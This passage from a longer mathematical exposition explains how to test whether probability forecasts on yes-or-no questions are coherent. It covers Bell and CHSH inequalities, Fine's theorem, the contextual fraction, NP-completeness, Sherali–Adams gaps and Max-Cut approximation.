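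A tester can also make a cyclic arrangement acyclic by asking for larger tables, as with BCE among the six questions. This works for any arrangement, but the tables can get very large, because a table for k yes-or-no questions has 2ᵏ entries. If the tester has asked about every pair of ten questions, the only way to make the arrangement acyclic is to ask the forecaster for the entire joint distribution, a table with 1,024 entries.

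Logically linked questions must also share a group. The theorem allows every combination of answers, so the group's table has to give probability zero to any combination that logic rules out. In the race with ten candidates at 9% each, the rule that exactly one of them wins links all ten questions, so they belong in one group. Splitting them into smaller groups loses that rule, and the forecasts are incoherent only because of it.

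## Bell's inequality and rings of questions

Physicists have studied rings of questions with a table for each pair of neighbors since 1964, when John Bell proved that no joint distribution fits certain predictions of quantum mechanics. Bell's argument uses very little physics, and later versions give a complete coherence test for a ring of any length. In this section, three questions with a table for every pair also count as a ring.

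### Bell's two particles

Bell (1964), in *On the Einstein Podolsky Rosen Paradox*, considered two particles that fly apart from a common source. Each passes a magnet that deflects it one way or the other, and an experimenter can set each magnet at any angle. Each angle is therefore a yes-or-no question about a particle. Quantum mechanics predicts that two magnets at the same angle always give opposite results. If turning one magnet can't affect the distant particle, each particle must have an answer to every question from the start. The proportions of particles with each combination of answers then form a joint distribution.

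Bell then compared three angles: a, b and c. Write P(a, b) for the average product of the two particles' results when one magnet is at angle a and the other at b, counting each result as +1 or −1. If the joint distribution exists, then

$$1+P(b,c)\;\ge\;|P(a,b)-P(a,c)|.$$

Suppose a and c are at right angles and b is halfway between them. Quantum mechanics then predicts about −0.71 for P(a, b) and P(b, c), and 0 for P(a, c). The left side is 0.29 and the right side is 0.71, so the inequality fails.

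Since the particles always give opposite results at the same angle, reversing the second particle's result shows what the first would have given at that angle. The predictions then imply that the first particle's results at a and b differ 14.6% of the time, as do its results at b and c, while its results at a and c differ 50% of the time. But whenever the results at a and c differ, the result at b must differ from one of them, so the results at a and c can differ at most 29.3% of the time.

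According to APS's *John Stewart Bell Quietly Rings in New Era of Quantum Theory*, Bell's paper received fewer than a dozen citations in its first six years. But experimenters who tested his inequality later won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics.

Bell's inequality assumes that measurements at equal angles give perfectly opposite results, which real equipment never quite achieves. In 1969 John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt published a version without that assumption, now known as the CHSH inequality. One experimenter chooses question A or C for the first particle, and the other chooses B or D for the second. They can test only one question on each particle, so they get tables for A and B, B and C, C and D, and D and A, which form a ring.

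### Four questions at 50%

The correlation of two yes-or-no questions, as physicists use the term here, is the probability that the answers agree minus the probability that they differ. It is 1 if they always agree and −1 if they always differ. With E(AB) for the correlation of A and B, the CHSH inequality is

$$E(AB)+E(BC)+E(CD)-E(DA)\;\le\;2.$$

Suppose a forecaster gives each of four events, A, B, C and D, a probability of 0.5. The forecaster also gives a probability of 0.85 that A and B have the same answer, and likewise for B and C and for C and D, but only 0.15 for D and A. The first three correlations are then 0.7 and the last is −0.7, so adding the first three and subtracting the last gives 2.8.

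The limit of 2 follows from a plain fact about chains. If A and D have different answers, then somewhere along the chain from A to B to C to D, two neighbors must have different answers. Therefore

$$P(A\ne D)\;\le\;P(A\ne B)+P(B\ne C)+P(C\ne D).$$

The forecaster's probabilities make the left side of the inequality 0.85 and the right side 0.45. Replacing each probability of a difference with (1 − E)/2 turns this inequality into the CHSH inequality.

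It also gives a Dutch book. The bettor sells a bet that A and D will differ for 0.85, and buys a bet on a difference in each of the other three pairs for 0.15. If A and D differ, at least one of the other pairs must differ too, so the bettor always keeps at least 0.40, or 0.10 per unit staked across the four bets. No other bets on the stated probabilities guarantee a higher rate, because changing each of the four probabilities by 0.10 would make them coherent, with 0.25 for each of the other three pairs and 0.75 for A and D.

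Yet the judgments about any three of the four questions are coherent. Without D, only the tables for A and B and for B and C remain. We can match both by tossing a coin for A, giving B the same answer as A with probability 0.85, and giving C the same answer as B with probability 0.85. The same procedure works whichever question is missing, with 0.15 in place of 0.85 for D and A.

The contradiction concerns A and C, a pair the forecaster never mentioned. A rarely differs from B, and B rarely differs from C, so A and C must agree with probability at least 0.70. But D usually agrees with C and rarely with A, so A and C can agree with probability at most 0.30. If a tester asked directly about A and C, any answer would produce a violation among three questions, either A, B and C or A, C and D.

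### Fine's theorem

Moving the minus sign in the CHSH inequality to another pair gives three more inequalities, and putting minus signs on any three of the four pairs gives another four. In 1982 the philosopher Arthur Fine proved that these eight inequalities are a complete test.

**Theorem.** Four tables that agree on their overlaps and form a ring of yes-or-no questions come from a joint distribution if and only if they satisfy all eight CHSH inequalities.

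Physicists already knew that a joint distribution implies the inequalities. In *Two Proofs of Fine's Theorem*, Halliwell (2014) says the striking part is the converse, that the inequalities imply a joint distribution. One proof of this uses the missing pair A and C, which splits the ring into two triangles.

A year before Fine, Suppes and Zanotti (1981), in *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?*, had solved the case of a triangle. For three questions X, Y and Z with probability 0.5 each, they showed that a joint distribution exists exactly when

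$$-1\;\le\;E(XY)+E(YZ)+E(XZ)\;\le\;1+2\min\{E(XY),E(YZ),E(XZ)\}.$$

The right-hand inequality means that no pair can differ more often than the other two pairs combined. The left-hand one means that the three probabilities of a difference add up to at most 2, because three yes-or-no answers can't all differ from one another. These are the same four conditions that three events in the coherent polytope had to meet beyond the conditions on each pair, so they also apply when the single probabilities aren't 0.5.

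For the triangle A, B and C, the condition limits the missing correlation to a range:

$$|E(AB)+E(BC)|-1\;\le\;E(AC)\;\le\;1-|E(AB)-E(BC)|.$$

The triangle C, D and A gives another range. If the two ranges have a value in common, then each triangle has a joint distribution, and the two distributions can share one table for A and C. The gluing formula from Vorob'ev's theorem combines them into a distribution for all four questions. In the example, the ranges are 0.4 to 1 and −1 to −0.4, so no value works. In general, the ranges meet exactly when

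$$|E(AB)+E(BC)|+|E(CD)-E(DA)|\le 2$$

and

$$|E(AB)-E(BC)|+|E(CD)+E(DA)|\le 2.$$

Writing out the absolute values gives four inequalities from each line, and together these are the eight CHSH inequalities. This calculation assumes that each question has probability 0.5, but the theorem holds for any probabilities of the individual questions.

*Contextuality, Complementarity, Signaling, and Bell tests* (2022) points out that Fine's theorem assumes overlap agreement. A forecaster who gives A a probability of 0.5 in one table and 0.6 in another is incoherent even if all eight inequalities hold. Physicists call overlap agreement "no-signalling" because two experimenters could send each other signals if one's results depended on the question asked at the other end.

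Suppes and Zanotti also proved that a set of yes-or-no variables has a common cause exactly when it has a joint distribution. A common cause is a variable that makes the others independent of one another once its value is known. When fever and headaches tend to occur together, for example, doctors look for a disease that causes both. Averaging over the values of a common cause gives a joint distribution. Given a joint distribution, one can take the possible world itself as the cause, since it fixes the value of every variable. Suppes and Zanotti admitted that such a cause is artificial and of little scientific interest. But the result shows why physicists who looked for "hidden variables" behind quantum measurements were working on a marginal problem.

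### Rings of any length

The chain argument works for any number of questions. Take n questions in a ring, Q₁ to Qₙ. If Q₁ and Qₙ have different answers, then some two neighbors along the chain between them have different answers, so

$$P(Q_1\ne Q_n)\;\le\;P(Q_1\ne Q_2)+\dots+P(Q_{n-1}\ne Q_n).$$

In correlations, this puts a plus sign on n − 1 pairs, a minus sign on one pair and a limit of n − 2 on the total. Replacing a question with its opposite changes the signs of the two pairs that contain it. The number of minus signs therefore stays odd, and by repeating the replacement one can reach every arrangement with an odd number of them. With Qₙ₊₁ standing for Q₁, the full set is

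$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\gamma_i\,E(Q_iQ_{i+1})\;\le\;n-2,\qquad \gamma_i=\pm1,\ \text{with an odd number of }-1\text{s}.$$

A ring of n questions has 2ⁿ⁻¹ of these inequalities, so a triangle has four and a ring of four has eight. *All noncontextuality inequalities for the n-cycle scenario* (Araújo, Quintino and colleagues, 2013) proves that they are sufficient for tables that agree on their overlaps. The proof extends Fine's. It cuts the ring into a triangle and a ring with one question fewer, finds the condition under which the same value for the missing pair works in both, and repeats the step for each longer ring.

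A ring of twenty questions has 524,288 inequalities, but the forecaster can violate only one of them. Any two of the inequalities have opposite signs on at least two pairs, and those pairs cancel when the inequalities are added. At most n − 2 pairs remain, each contributing at most 2, so the two left-hand sides add up to at most 2(n − 2) and can't both exceed n − 2. A tester can find the violated inequality quickly, without trying all 524,288.

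The judgments pass every test on fewer than n questions, however badly the full ring fails. Removing one question leaves only chains, and because chains have no cycles, agreement on overlaps is enough to make the judgments on them coherent.

Longer rings need stronger correlations to be incoherent. Suppose all the correlations in a ring of n questions have the same strength, with one pair negative and the rest positive. Chaves (2013) calculates in *Entropic inequalities as a necessary and sufficient condition to noncontextuality and locality* that the ring is incoherent only if that strength exceeds (n − 2)/n. The n − 1 positive pairs must then each agree, and the negative pair must differ, with a probability above 1 − 1/n. A longer chain has more places where neighbors can differ, so even small probabilities of a difference can add up to explain why its ends differ. The table shows the threshold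 for several lengths, along with the sure gain from one bet on each pair when the probability is 0.85, as in the earlier example.

| Questions in the ring | Incoherent above | Sure gain at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.750 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.833 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.857 | none |
| 100 | 0.990 | none |

With perfect correlations, the sure gain is 1 for a ring of any length. So a large contradiction can be hidden in a long ring, but only if the forecaster treats neighboring questions as almost interchangeable. A ring of a hundred loosely related forecasts is coherent as long as its tables agree.

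The ring inequalities guarantee coherence only when the forecaster's pairs form a single ring. Suppes and Zanotti (1991), in *New Bell-Type Inequalities for N > 4*, found many further conditions for larger sets of questions. For example, suppose a forecaster gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 on each of five questions and says the answers in each of the ten pairs differ with probability 2/3. The probabilities for any four questions are coherent, because splitting four answers evenly between yes and no makes four of the six pairs differ. But with five answers, at most six of the ten pairs can differ, so the average probability of a difference can't exceed 0.6. The forecaster is therefore incoherent, even though every ring inequality holds.

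### Bell's inequalities as Boole's conditions

Itamar Pitowsky, a philosopher of physics, recognized in the 1980s and 1990s that Bell's inequalities belong to the family Boole had studied. He defined the correlation polytope, the coherent polytope for a list of single events and combinations of them, usually pairs. The inequalities that define its faces are Boole's conditions. When the pairs form a ring of four, some of these inequalities are the CHSH inequalities. *George Boole and the Bell inequalities* (2004) concludes that Bell's inequalities can be derived from mathematics alone.

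One can even derive these inequalities by counting. *Classical logic, classical probability, and quantum mechanics* (Abramsky, 2020) reviews a result that Abramsky proved with the physicist Lucien Hardy. If at most K statements in a list can be true together, the probabilities of all the statements in the list can't add up to more than K, because the total is the average number of true statements. In the ring of four, the statements are that A and B agree, B and C agree, C and D agree, and D and A differ. At most three can be true, but the forecaster's probabilities add up to 4 × 0.85 = 3.4. The forecaster who gave ten candidates a 9% chance each breaks the same rule, because at most nine of them can lose, but their probabilities of losing add up to 9.1. Abramsky and Hardy proved that for agreeing tables, every face of the polytope comes from a count of this kind, if the list may repeat statements.

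Pitowsky thought that quantum experiments leave us living "on the edge of a logical contradiction", since they regularly violate Boole's conditions. Abramsky considers this too strong, because the experimenters measure each pair of questions on a separate sample of particles, and each resulting table is an ordinary probability distribution. No single distribution lies behind all the tables, but classical logic and probability can describe that situation without contradiction. This seems right, and it applies equally to a forecaster whose answers violate a Bell inequality. The violation shows that the answers have no joint distribution, but it doesn't show that the forecaster involves any quantum physics.

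A forecaster reads each pair of questions before answering, and so can violate Bell's inequality simply by giving answers that don't fit together. The physical experiments are puzzling because the particles seem to have no access to the questions in advance. *Contextual Semantics* (Abramsky, 2014) describes the particles' source as a machine that loads answers for two distant people to read. The machine could easily produce any tables if it had their questions in advance. Quantum mechanics allows a CHSH sum of at most 2√2, or about 2.83, while a forecaster can state tables with any sum up to 4. A sum of 2.8 is within the quantum range, but it isn't evidence of quantum physics, because anyone can write down the tables in the example.

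### Agreeing parts without a whole

Abramsky and the economist Adam Brandenburger gave a general account of these cases in *The Sheaf-Theoretic Structure Of Non-Locality and Contextuality* (2011). It uses sheaf theory, a branch of mathematics about when local pieces of information combine into a global whole. For example, one can join two weather maps of neighboring regions into a single map if they show the same temperatures where they overlap. With definite values like these, agreement on the overlaps is enough for any number of maps.

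Abramsky and Brandenburger treat each table as a local piece and a joint distribution as a global whole that reproduces every piece. Unlike the temperatures, the tables can agree on every overlap and still have no joint distribution. Abramsky describes such data as "locally consistent, but globally inconsistent". The tables are called "contextual" because they can't be explained by answers, even randomly chosen ones, that don't depend on which questions are asked together.

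The account distinguishes three strengths of contradiction. In the forecaster's tables with 0.85 and 0.15, every combination of answers is possible, so only the exact probabilities reveal the problem. A stronger kind, which Hardy discovered, doesn't depend on the exact probabilities. Suppose A and B sometimes both happen, A and D never both happen, B and C never both happen, and at least one of C and D always happens. When A and B both happen, neither C nor D can, which contradicts the last statement. Some patterns of answers still fit all four tables, but none of them includes both A and B. In the strongest kind, no pattern fits all the tables, as in a ring with perfect correlations and an odd number of negative pairs.

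### The contextual fraction

These three strengths don't give a number. Abramsky, Barbosa and Mansfield (2017), in *The Contextual Fraction as a Measure of Contextuality*, measured how much of a set of tables a joint distribution can explain. They split the tables into a weighted average,

$$\text{stated tables}=\lambda\,(\text{coherent tables})+(1-\lambda)\,(\text{other agreeing tables}),$$

with λ as large as possible. The contextual fraction is the remainder, 1 − λ. It is 0 for coherent tables and 1 for the strongest kind of contradiction.

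For the ring of four with a CHSH sum of 2.8, the contextual fraction is 0.4. Every pattern of answers breaks at least one of four statements: that each of the first three pairs agrees, and that the last pair differs. The forecaster gives each statement a 0.15 probability of being broken, for a total of 0.60, so patterns of answers can explain at most 0.60 of the tables. They reach this limit because eight patterns break exactly one statement, and giving each a weight of 0.075 uses up the 0.60 without exceeding any entry in the tables. The remaining 0.40 is a ring with perfect correlations.

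In general, a linear program finds the largest total weight that one can place on the possible worlds without exceeding any table entry. Abramsky and colleagues proved that the contextual fraction also equals the largest violation of any Bell inequality, measured as a share of the largest violation possible. For the example, this is

$$\frac{2.8-2}{4-2}=0.4.$$

*Graph Approach to Extended Contextuality* (2019) notes that the tables in a ring violate only one inequality, so the one calculation is enough. The contextual fraction also equals the bettor's sure gain from one bet on each pair, but the arbitrage profit, which divides the stake among four bets, is only 0.10. The two numbers therefore rank rings of different lengths differently. With perfect correlations, the contextual fraction is 1 at every length, while the arbitrage profit for the pairs is 1/n in a ring of length n.

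Measured tables rarely agree exactly on their overlaps, which complicates the analysis of real data. *ConteXtuAlity* (Vallée, 2026) presents software for these calculations and applies it to a published experiment by Radek Lapkiewicz and colleagues on a ring of five questions. The correlations add up to about 3.89 in magnitude, above the limit of 3, which gives a contextual fraction of 0.447. However, the experimenters had measured the first question in one way alongside the second question and in another way alongside the fifth. When Vallée treated these two measurements as separate questions, the ring became a chain, and the contextual fraction fell to 0.065.

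In a chain, the remaining 0.065 can only come from small disagreements on the overlaps. For example, one table gives an answer to the third question a probability of 0.473, and the next table gives the same answer 0.429. Most of the original 0.447 therefore depends on the assumption that the two measurements of the first question measured the same thing. A tester has to make the same assumption about a forecaster, who may interpret a question differently depending on which question it is paired with.

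## How much small tests can miss, and what a complete test costs

A hundred yes-or-no questions contain 3,921,225 groups of four. Each group has only sixteen possible patterns of answers, and a computer testing a thousand groups a second would finish in a little over an hour. A test of all hundred questions together involves 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Listing them at a billion a second would take about forty trillion years. Going from 100 questions to 200 multiplies the number of groups of four by about sixteen and squares the number of patterns for the whole set.

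The ring inequalities show that a tester can sometimes skip the list of patterns. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, explains why no known shortcut works for every set of questions and shows how large an error the small tests can miss.

### Probabilistic satisfiability

In 1988 George Georgakopoulos, Dimitris Kavvadias and Christos Papadimitriou proved that probabilistic satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the probabilities assigned to a set of logical formulas are coherent, is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A fast method for solving one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found one, and most computer scientists think none exists (P ≠ NP).

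Judgments about single events and pairs are enough to make the problem hard. Suppose someone is about to color a map in red, green and blue. A forecaster gives each state a probability of 1/3 for each color, and a probability of 0 for having two colors at once or sharing a color with a neighboring state. A state's three colors exclude one another and their probabilities add up to 1, so the state is certain to get exactly one color. Every pattern of answers with a positive probability is therefore a proper coloring of the map.

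The forecasts are coherent exactly when the map has a proper coloring. Such a coloring is enough because shuffling its three colors at random gives each state each color with probability 1/3. Testing these forecasts therefore means deciding whether three colors are enough for the map, which is an NP-complete problem.

Three colors aren't enough for Nevada and its five neighbors. Nevada uses one color, and the other two would have to alternate around a ring of five states, which is impossible because five is odd. But any five of the eighteen questions concern at most five of the six states, and three colors are enough for any five of those states. The forecasts therefore pass every test of up to five questions.

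In ordinary logic, it's easy to check a set of rules for consistency when each rule concerns only two statements. Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved that adding probabilities makes even this case NP-complete. Pitowsky proved in 1991 that it is also NP-complete to decide whether a list of probabilities for single events and pairs lies in the correlation polytope.

Coherence always has a fairly short proof, because any coherent list of m probabilities comes from a joint distribution on at most m + 1 patterns of answers. For a hundred events and all 4,950 pairs, the proof lists at most 5,051 patterns and their weights. Incoherence is harder to prove. A bettor can present a list of bets, but confirming that they always win requires finding the pattern with the worst result for the bettor, which is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) when the bets are on pairs. Unless every NP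 problem also has short proofs for its "no" answers, which few researchers expect, some incoherent forecasts have no short proof of incoherence.

None of this proves that a complete test must take exponential time. Many researchers had assumed something close to that, known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models disproved it in October 2026. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the refutation doesn't establish that P equals NP. A fast method for every case remains unlikely, but it isn't safe to assume that the running time doubles with each added question.

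### Forecasts as cuts of a network

Max-Cut, a problem computer scientists have studied for decades, is useful for measuring what small tests miss. It starts with a network of dots joined by lines, and the task is to split the dots into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups.

The dots can stand for yes-or-no questions, and the lines for pairs of questions where a forecaster has stated the probability that the answers differ. A cut then separates the questions answered yes from those answered no, and the best cut gives the largest share of linked pairs that can differ at once. If the forecaster's average probability of a difference is higher than this share, a bettor can sell the forecaster an equal bet on a difference in every linked pair and be sure to gain at least the excess per unit staked. The papers on Max-Cut are about algorithms, so this translation into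 forecasts and bets, here and below, is an inference from their results.

The Higman–Sims graph is a network of 100 dots and 1,100 links. Each dot has 22 links, and no three dots are all linked to one another. Suppose the dots stand for events, and a forecaster gives each event a probability of 0.5 and is certain that exactly one event in every linked pair will happen. For any four events, some set of outcomes satisfies this condition, because only three mutually linked events could prevent it. Tossing a fair coin to choose between those outcomes and their opposites gives each event a probability of 0.5, so the forecaster passes all 3,921,225 tests of size four.

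But at most 750 of the linked pairs can have differing answers, however the hundred questions are answered. The bettor collects 1,100 and pays out at most 750, a sure gain of 0.318 per unit staked. A test of size five would have found a contradiction, because the network contains rings of five.

### Tables that agree on every small group

A tester can strengthen small tests without making the groups larger. Separate tests of size three on A, B, C and on A, C, D each check whether some probability table fits the forecaster's judgments. If the forecaster never stated anything about A and C together, the two tables can give that pair different joint probabilities, and the forecaster still passes both tests.

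The Sherali–Adams hierarchy, introduced in 1990 for optimization problems, removes this freedom. At level r, the tester must find a table for every group of up to r questions. The tables must match the forecaster's judgments and agree on every overlap. In *From Weak to Strong LP Gaps for all CSPs*, Ghosh and Tulsiani (2018) state the agreement condition in terms of nested groups, requiring each group's table to agree with the table for every smaller group inside it.

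The ring of four with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15 passes every separate test of size three, but it fails at level three because the tables for its two triangles can't have the same joint probabilities for A and C. Any ring can be divided into triangles, so level three detects every violated ring inequality this way. The forecaster with 1,100 certain differences therefore fails at level three too.

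The stronger test takes more computation because the tester can no longer treat the groups separately. For a hundred questions, the whole-set test is level one hundred, and even level four needs a single linear program with 3,921,225 tables of sixteen entries each, or 62,739,600 unknowns.

Tables that agree with each other can still be wrong about the whole. *Subexponential LPs Approximate Max-Cut* (Hopkins, Schramm and Trevisan, 2020) gives a larger version of the always-different example, in which every pair of questions is linked and certain to differ. These tables agree at level two, but a real pattern of answers can make at most about half the pairs differ. With a hundred questions, the best pattern is an even split, which separates 2,500 of the 4,950 pairs, or 50.5%.

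Testing larger groups reduces this error. For groups of size k, suppose each group's table splits the answers as evenly as possible between yes and no, with all such splits equally likely. The probabilities for any smaller group then depend only on its size, so the tables agree where groups overlap and pass the test. For each k, the next table gives the probability that two answers differ and the sure gain per unit staked that the test misses among a hundred questions.

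| Largest group (k) | Probability of a difference in each pair | Sure gain missed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.162 |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 0.556 | 0.051 |
| 20 | 0.526 | 0.021 |
| 50 | 0.510 | 0.005 |

The same tables work for any network of linked pairs, so agreement on groups of size k can never show that fewer than about 1/2 + 1/(2k) of the linked pairs differ, even when fewer do. O'Donnell and Schramm (2018) prove a general limit of this form in *Sherali–Adams Strikes Back*.

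### Agreement on very large groups

Tests on large groups of questions can still miss errors close to the largest possible when each question has links to only a few of the others. The examples for Vorob'ev's theorem did not show this, because the contradictions in them shrank as the groups grew, and the errors in the last table shrink too.

Charikar, Makarychev and Makarychev, in *Integrality Gaps for Sherali–Adams Relaxations*, proved this in 2009. For every ε > 0, there is a γ > 0 such that large networks of n questions exist with two properties:

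- Agreeing tables on all groups of up to about n^γ questions give linked pairs an average probability of at least 1 − ε of differing.
- No pattern of answers makes more than a share of 1/2 + ε of the linked pairs differ.

Their theorem counts rounds of the hierarchy, in a version that starts from pairs of questions. They show that having agreeing tables on all groups of up to 2r + 3 questions is enough to survive r rounds. One round corresponds to groups of up to five questions, and ten rounds to groups of up to 23. The theorem allows the number of rounds to grow like n^γ.

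With ε = 0.01, a bettor sells bets on a difference at an average price of 0.99 and pays out on at most 51% of them, for a sure gain of at least 0.48 per unit staked. The sure gain from bets of this kind cannot exceed 0.50, because tossing a fair coin for each question is coherent and makes every pair differ with probability 0.5. So the forecaster passes the test with almost the worst possible judgments.

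The construction uses a random network in which each question has the same number of links, Δ. Most of its rings are long, so a small neighborhood looks like a tree, and on a tree the answers can alternate at every link. For two questions d links apart, Charikar and colleagues start from a probability of differing of about

$$\frac{1-(-1)^d(1-\mu)^d}{2},$$

where μ is a small amount of noise. Linked questions then almost always differ, questions two links apart almost always agree, and distant questions have almost nothing to do with each other.

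The questions in any small group can be placed as points on a sphere, at distances that follow from these probabilities. Linked questions end up at nearly opposite points. A random slice through the center of the sphere then decides the answers, with yes on one side and no on the other, so linked questions almost always get different answers.

The distances determine the arrangement of the points up to a rotation of the sphere, and rotating the sphere does not change the probabilities given by a random slice. Each group's table therefore depends only on the distances within the group, so overlapping groups agree on the points they share. The construction cannot work for the whole network, because placing all n points on one sphere would give a joint distribution, and no joint distribution can make nearly all the linked pairs differ.

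The theorem shows that no fixed group size is large enough for every set of questions, even for finding errors of 0.48. It is of very little use for a hundred questions, because a smaller ε requires a smaller γ, and if γ were 0.1, n^γ would reach ten only with ten billion questions. The Higman–Sims example is a better guide to a hundred questions, but it applies only to separate tests.

Very large groups do help. Hopkins and colleagues prove that checking groups of size n^α, for any α above zero, always beats the factor of one half by some fixed amount. O'Donnell and Schramm show that for random networks with enough links per question (some large constant times a million), about n^(1/3) rounds are enough to prove that at most 51% of the pairs differ. Both methods involve far too many groups for a practical test.

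### Cheap checks of the whole set

A much easier test catches all of these forecasters. If each yes counts as +1 and each no as −1, the average square of the total can't be negative under any joint distribution. When every event has probability 0.5, that average for a hundred questions equals 100 plus the sum of the correlations over all 9,900 ordered pairs. If the two answers in every pair differ with probability 2/3, each correlation is −1/3, so the average square would be 100 − 3,300 = −3,200, which is impossible. This calculation finds an error that checking every group of four questions misses.

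The tester can also multiply the answers by any weights before adding them up, and the average square still can't be negative. When the forecaster has judged only the linked pairs, the same idea gives a limit on cuts. Let A be the grid with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 elsewhere, and let λ be its lowest eigenvalue, which is the smallest possible value of Σ Aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ divided by Σ xᵢ² for any numbers x. If each question has Δ links,

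$$\text{share of linked pairs that differ}\;=\;\frac12-\frac{1}{2n\Delta}\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}x_ix_j\;\le\;\frac12+\frac{|\lambda|}{2\Delta}.$$

A computer can find λ quickly. For the Higman–Sims graph, λ is −8, which gives a limit of 1/2 + 8/44, or exactly 750 of the 1,100 pairs. For the random networks in the last theorem, the limit is close to one half when Δ is large, as O'Donnell and Schramm explain. The forecaster who passes the checks on groups of size n^γ therefore fails this one.

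The weighting test isn't complete either. If each pair of three events is said to differ with probability 0.75, no weighting gives a negative average square. A test of size three finds the contradiction, because at most two of the three pairs can differ at once, so the three probabilities can sum to at most 2, and here they sum to 2.25. A tester should use both checks, since each takes little computation and catches errors the other misses.

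Replacing agreement on small groups with better linear conditions doesn't help much. Chan, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Approximate constraint satisfaction requires large LP relaxations*, consider every linear program for Max-Cut whose conditions depend only on the number of questions, n. If the number of conditions grows only as a power of n, the program still misses errors of nearly one half on some networks. This result doesn't apply to the weighted squares, because they impose a condition for every choice of weights, and there are infinitely many choices.

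Judgments about three events at a time are harder to check. Suppose a forecaster is certain of each of many statements such as "A happens, or B doesn't, or C does". Chan and colleagues cite a theorem by Grant Schoenebeck that the forecaster's tables can agree on groups containing a fixed fraction of all the questions, and also satisfy the conditions on squares, even though no pattern of outcomes makes more than about 7/8 of the statements true. The bettor's sure gain is then close to 1/8. This limit is serious because, as Ghosh (2025) notes in *Some Applications and Limitations of Convex Optimization Hierarchies*, most known efficient algorithms belong to one of these two families of tests.

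### Questions with few overlaps

A tester may never meet the hard cases. In one favorable case, which follows from Vorob'ev's theorem, every judgment fits inside an acyclic arrangement of small groups, and agreement between those groups' tables is a complete test. The treewidth of a network is one less than the size of the largest group in the best such arrangement. Gupta, Talwar and Witmer (2013), in *Sparsest Cut on Bounded Treewidth Graphs*, credit Martin Wainwright and Michael Jordan with conditions of this kind under which the Sherali–Adams test is exact.

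A ring of a hundred questions has treewidth two. Cutting it into 98 triangles replaces the 2¹⁰⁰ patterns with tables totaling 784 entries. For a hundred regions in a ten-by-ten grid, with a judgment about each pair of neighbors, the treewidth is ten. The tester needs at most 90 tables of 2,048 entries, or 184,320 entries in all, which an ordinary linear program can easily handle. With a judgment about every pair of regions, the treewidth is 99 and the tester needs all 2¹⁰⁰ entries.

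The arrangement has to cover all the judgments. Gupta and colleagues study a problem with two sets of pairs, one with treewidth two and the other unrestricted, and prove that even finding a very close approximation is NP-hard. So a few extra judgments about distant pairs that raise the treewidth can make an easy set of forecasts hard to test.

### Searching for a violated ring

A network can contain a huge number of rings, each with its own inequalities. Francisco Barahona and Ali Ridha Mahjoub showed in 1986 that a tester can check all these inequalities by computing shortest paths.

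Every ring inequality corresponds to a way of labeling each pair in the ring "same" or "different", with an odd number of "different" labels. No pattern of answers satisfies all the labels, so at least one label is always wrong, and the probabilities that each label is wrong must add up to at least 1.

The search for a violation uses two copies of every question. For each linked pair, a line joins the two questions within each copy, and its length is the probability that their answers differ. Lines also join each question in one copy to the other question of the pair in the other copy, and their length is the probability that the answers agree. A path from a question to its own second copy crosses between the copies an odd number of times, so it traces a ring with an odd number of "different" labels. If the shortest such path is shorter than 1, the forecasts are incoherent. In the ring of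 four, each step has length 0.15, for a total of 0.60. The shortfall of 0.40 is the bettor's sure gain from one bet on each pair.

For a hundred questions, this takes a hundred shortest-path searches on a network of two hundred dots. Barahona and Mahjoub also determined when the search is a complete test for the probabilities that pairs of answers differ. O'Donnell and Schramm note that it is complete for every network in which deleting unneeded dots and then merging linked ones can't produce five dots with every pair linked. This includes every network that can be drawn on paper without crossing lines, such as the ten-by-ten grid. The smallest case where the search fails is the earlier example of five questions, where each pair of answers differs with probability 2/3 and every ring inequality holds.

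This assumes that each event has probability 0.5. Otherwise, the tester adds a question about something that never happens and links it to all the others. The probability of an event is then the probability that its answer differs from the answer to the added question. The completeness condition must hold for this enlarged network, which is a stricter requirement.

### Random samples when most pairs are linked

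Sampling works when the forecaster has judged a large fraction of all the pairs. Suppose the forecaster gives every pair among a hundred questions a 2/3 probability of having different answers. Betting against those judgments on any five questions then guarantees a gain of 0.067 per unit staked. The guaranteed gain rises to 0.111 for any ten questions, 0.140 for any twenty, and 0.162 for the whole set.

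Noga Alon, Wenceslas Fernandez de la Vega, Ravi Kannan and Marek Karpinski proved a general result of this kind in the early 2000s. The best cut of a random sample of dots, measured as a share of all possible pairs, is probably close to the best cut of the whole network. The sample size needed depends on the desired accuracy but not on the number of dots in the network. A tester could therefore use a sample to estimate the largest share of pairs that can differ, and compare it with the forecaster's average.

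Their guarantee requires a sample on the order of log(1/ε)/ε⁴ for an error of ε. At ε = 0.1, that is tens of thousands of questions, so the theorem is useful for a set of millions but not for a set of a hundred. Samples can work much better in practice, as the example shows, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. Sampling also fails when links are sparse, because a small random sample of questions will contain hardly any linked pairs.

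### What the Unique Games proof settles

Checking exact coherence has been known to be NP-complete since 1988, but a tester might need to find only the larger errors. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a fast method that does this for Max-Cut. It uses the conditions on weighted squares to compute an upper limit on the share of pairs that can differ, then uses a random slice to find a cut at least 0.878 times as large as that limit. So if a forecaster's average is more than about 14% above the largest possible share, the method always proves that the average is too high.

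For three decades nobody knew whether a fast method could beat a ratio of 0.878, and *Max-Cut without the Unique Games crutch* still listed the problem as open in August 2026. Researchers had proved that beating 16/17, or about 0.941, is NP-hard. Between those two ratios they had only a conditional result, published in 2007, in which Subhash Khot, Guy Kindler, Elchanan Mossel and Ryan O'Donnell showed that 0.878 is the limit if the Unique Games Conjecture is true.

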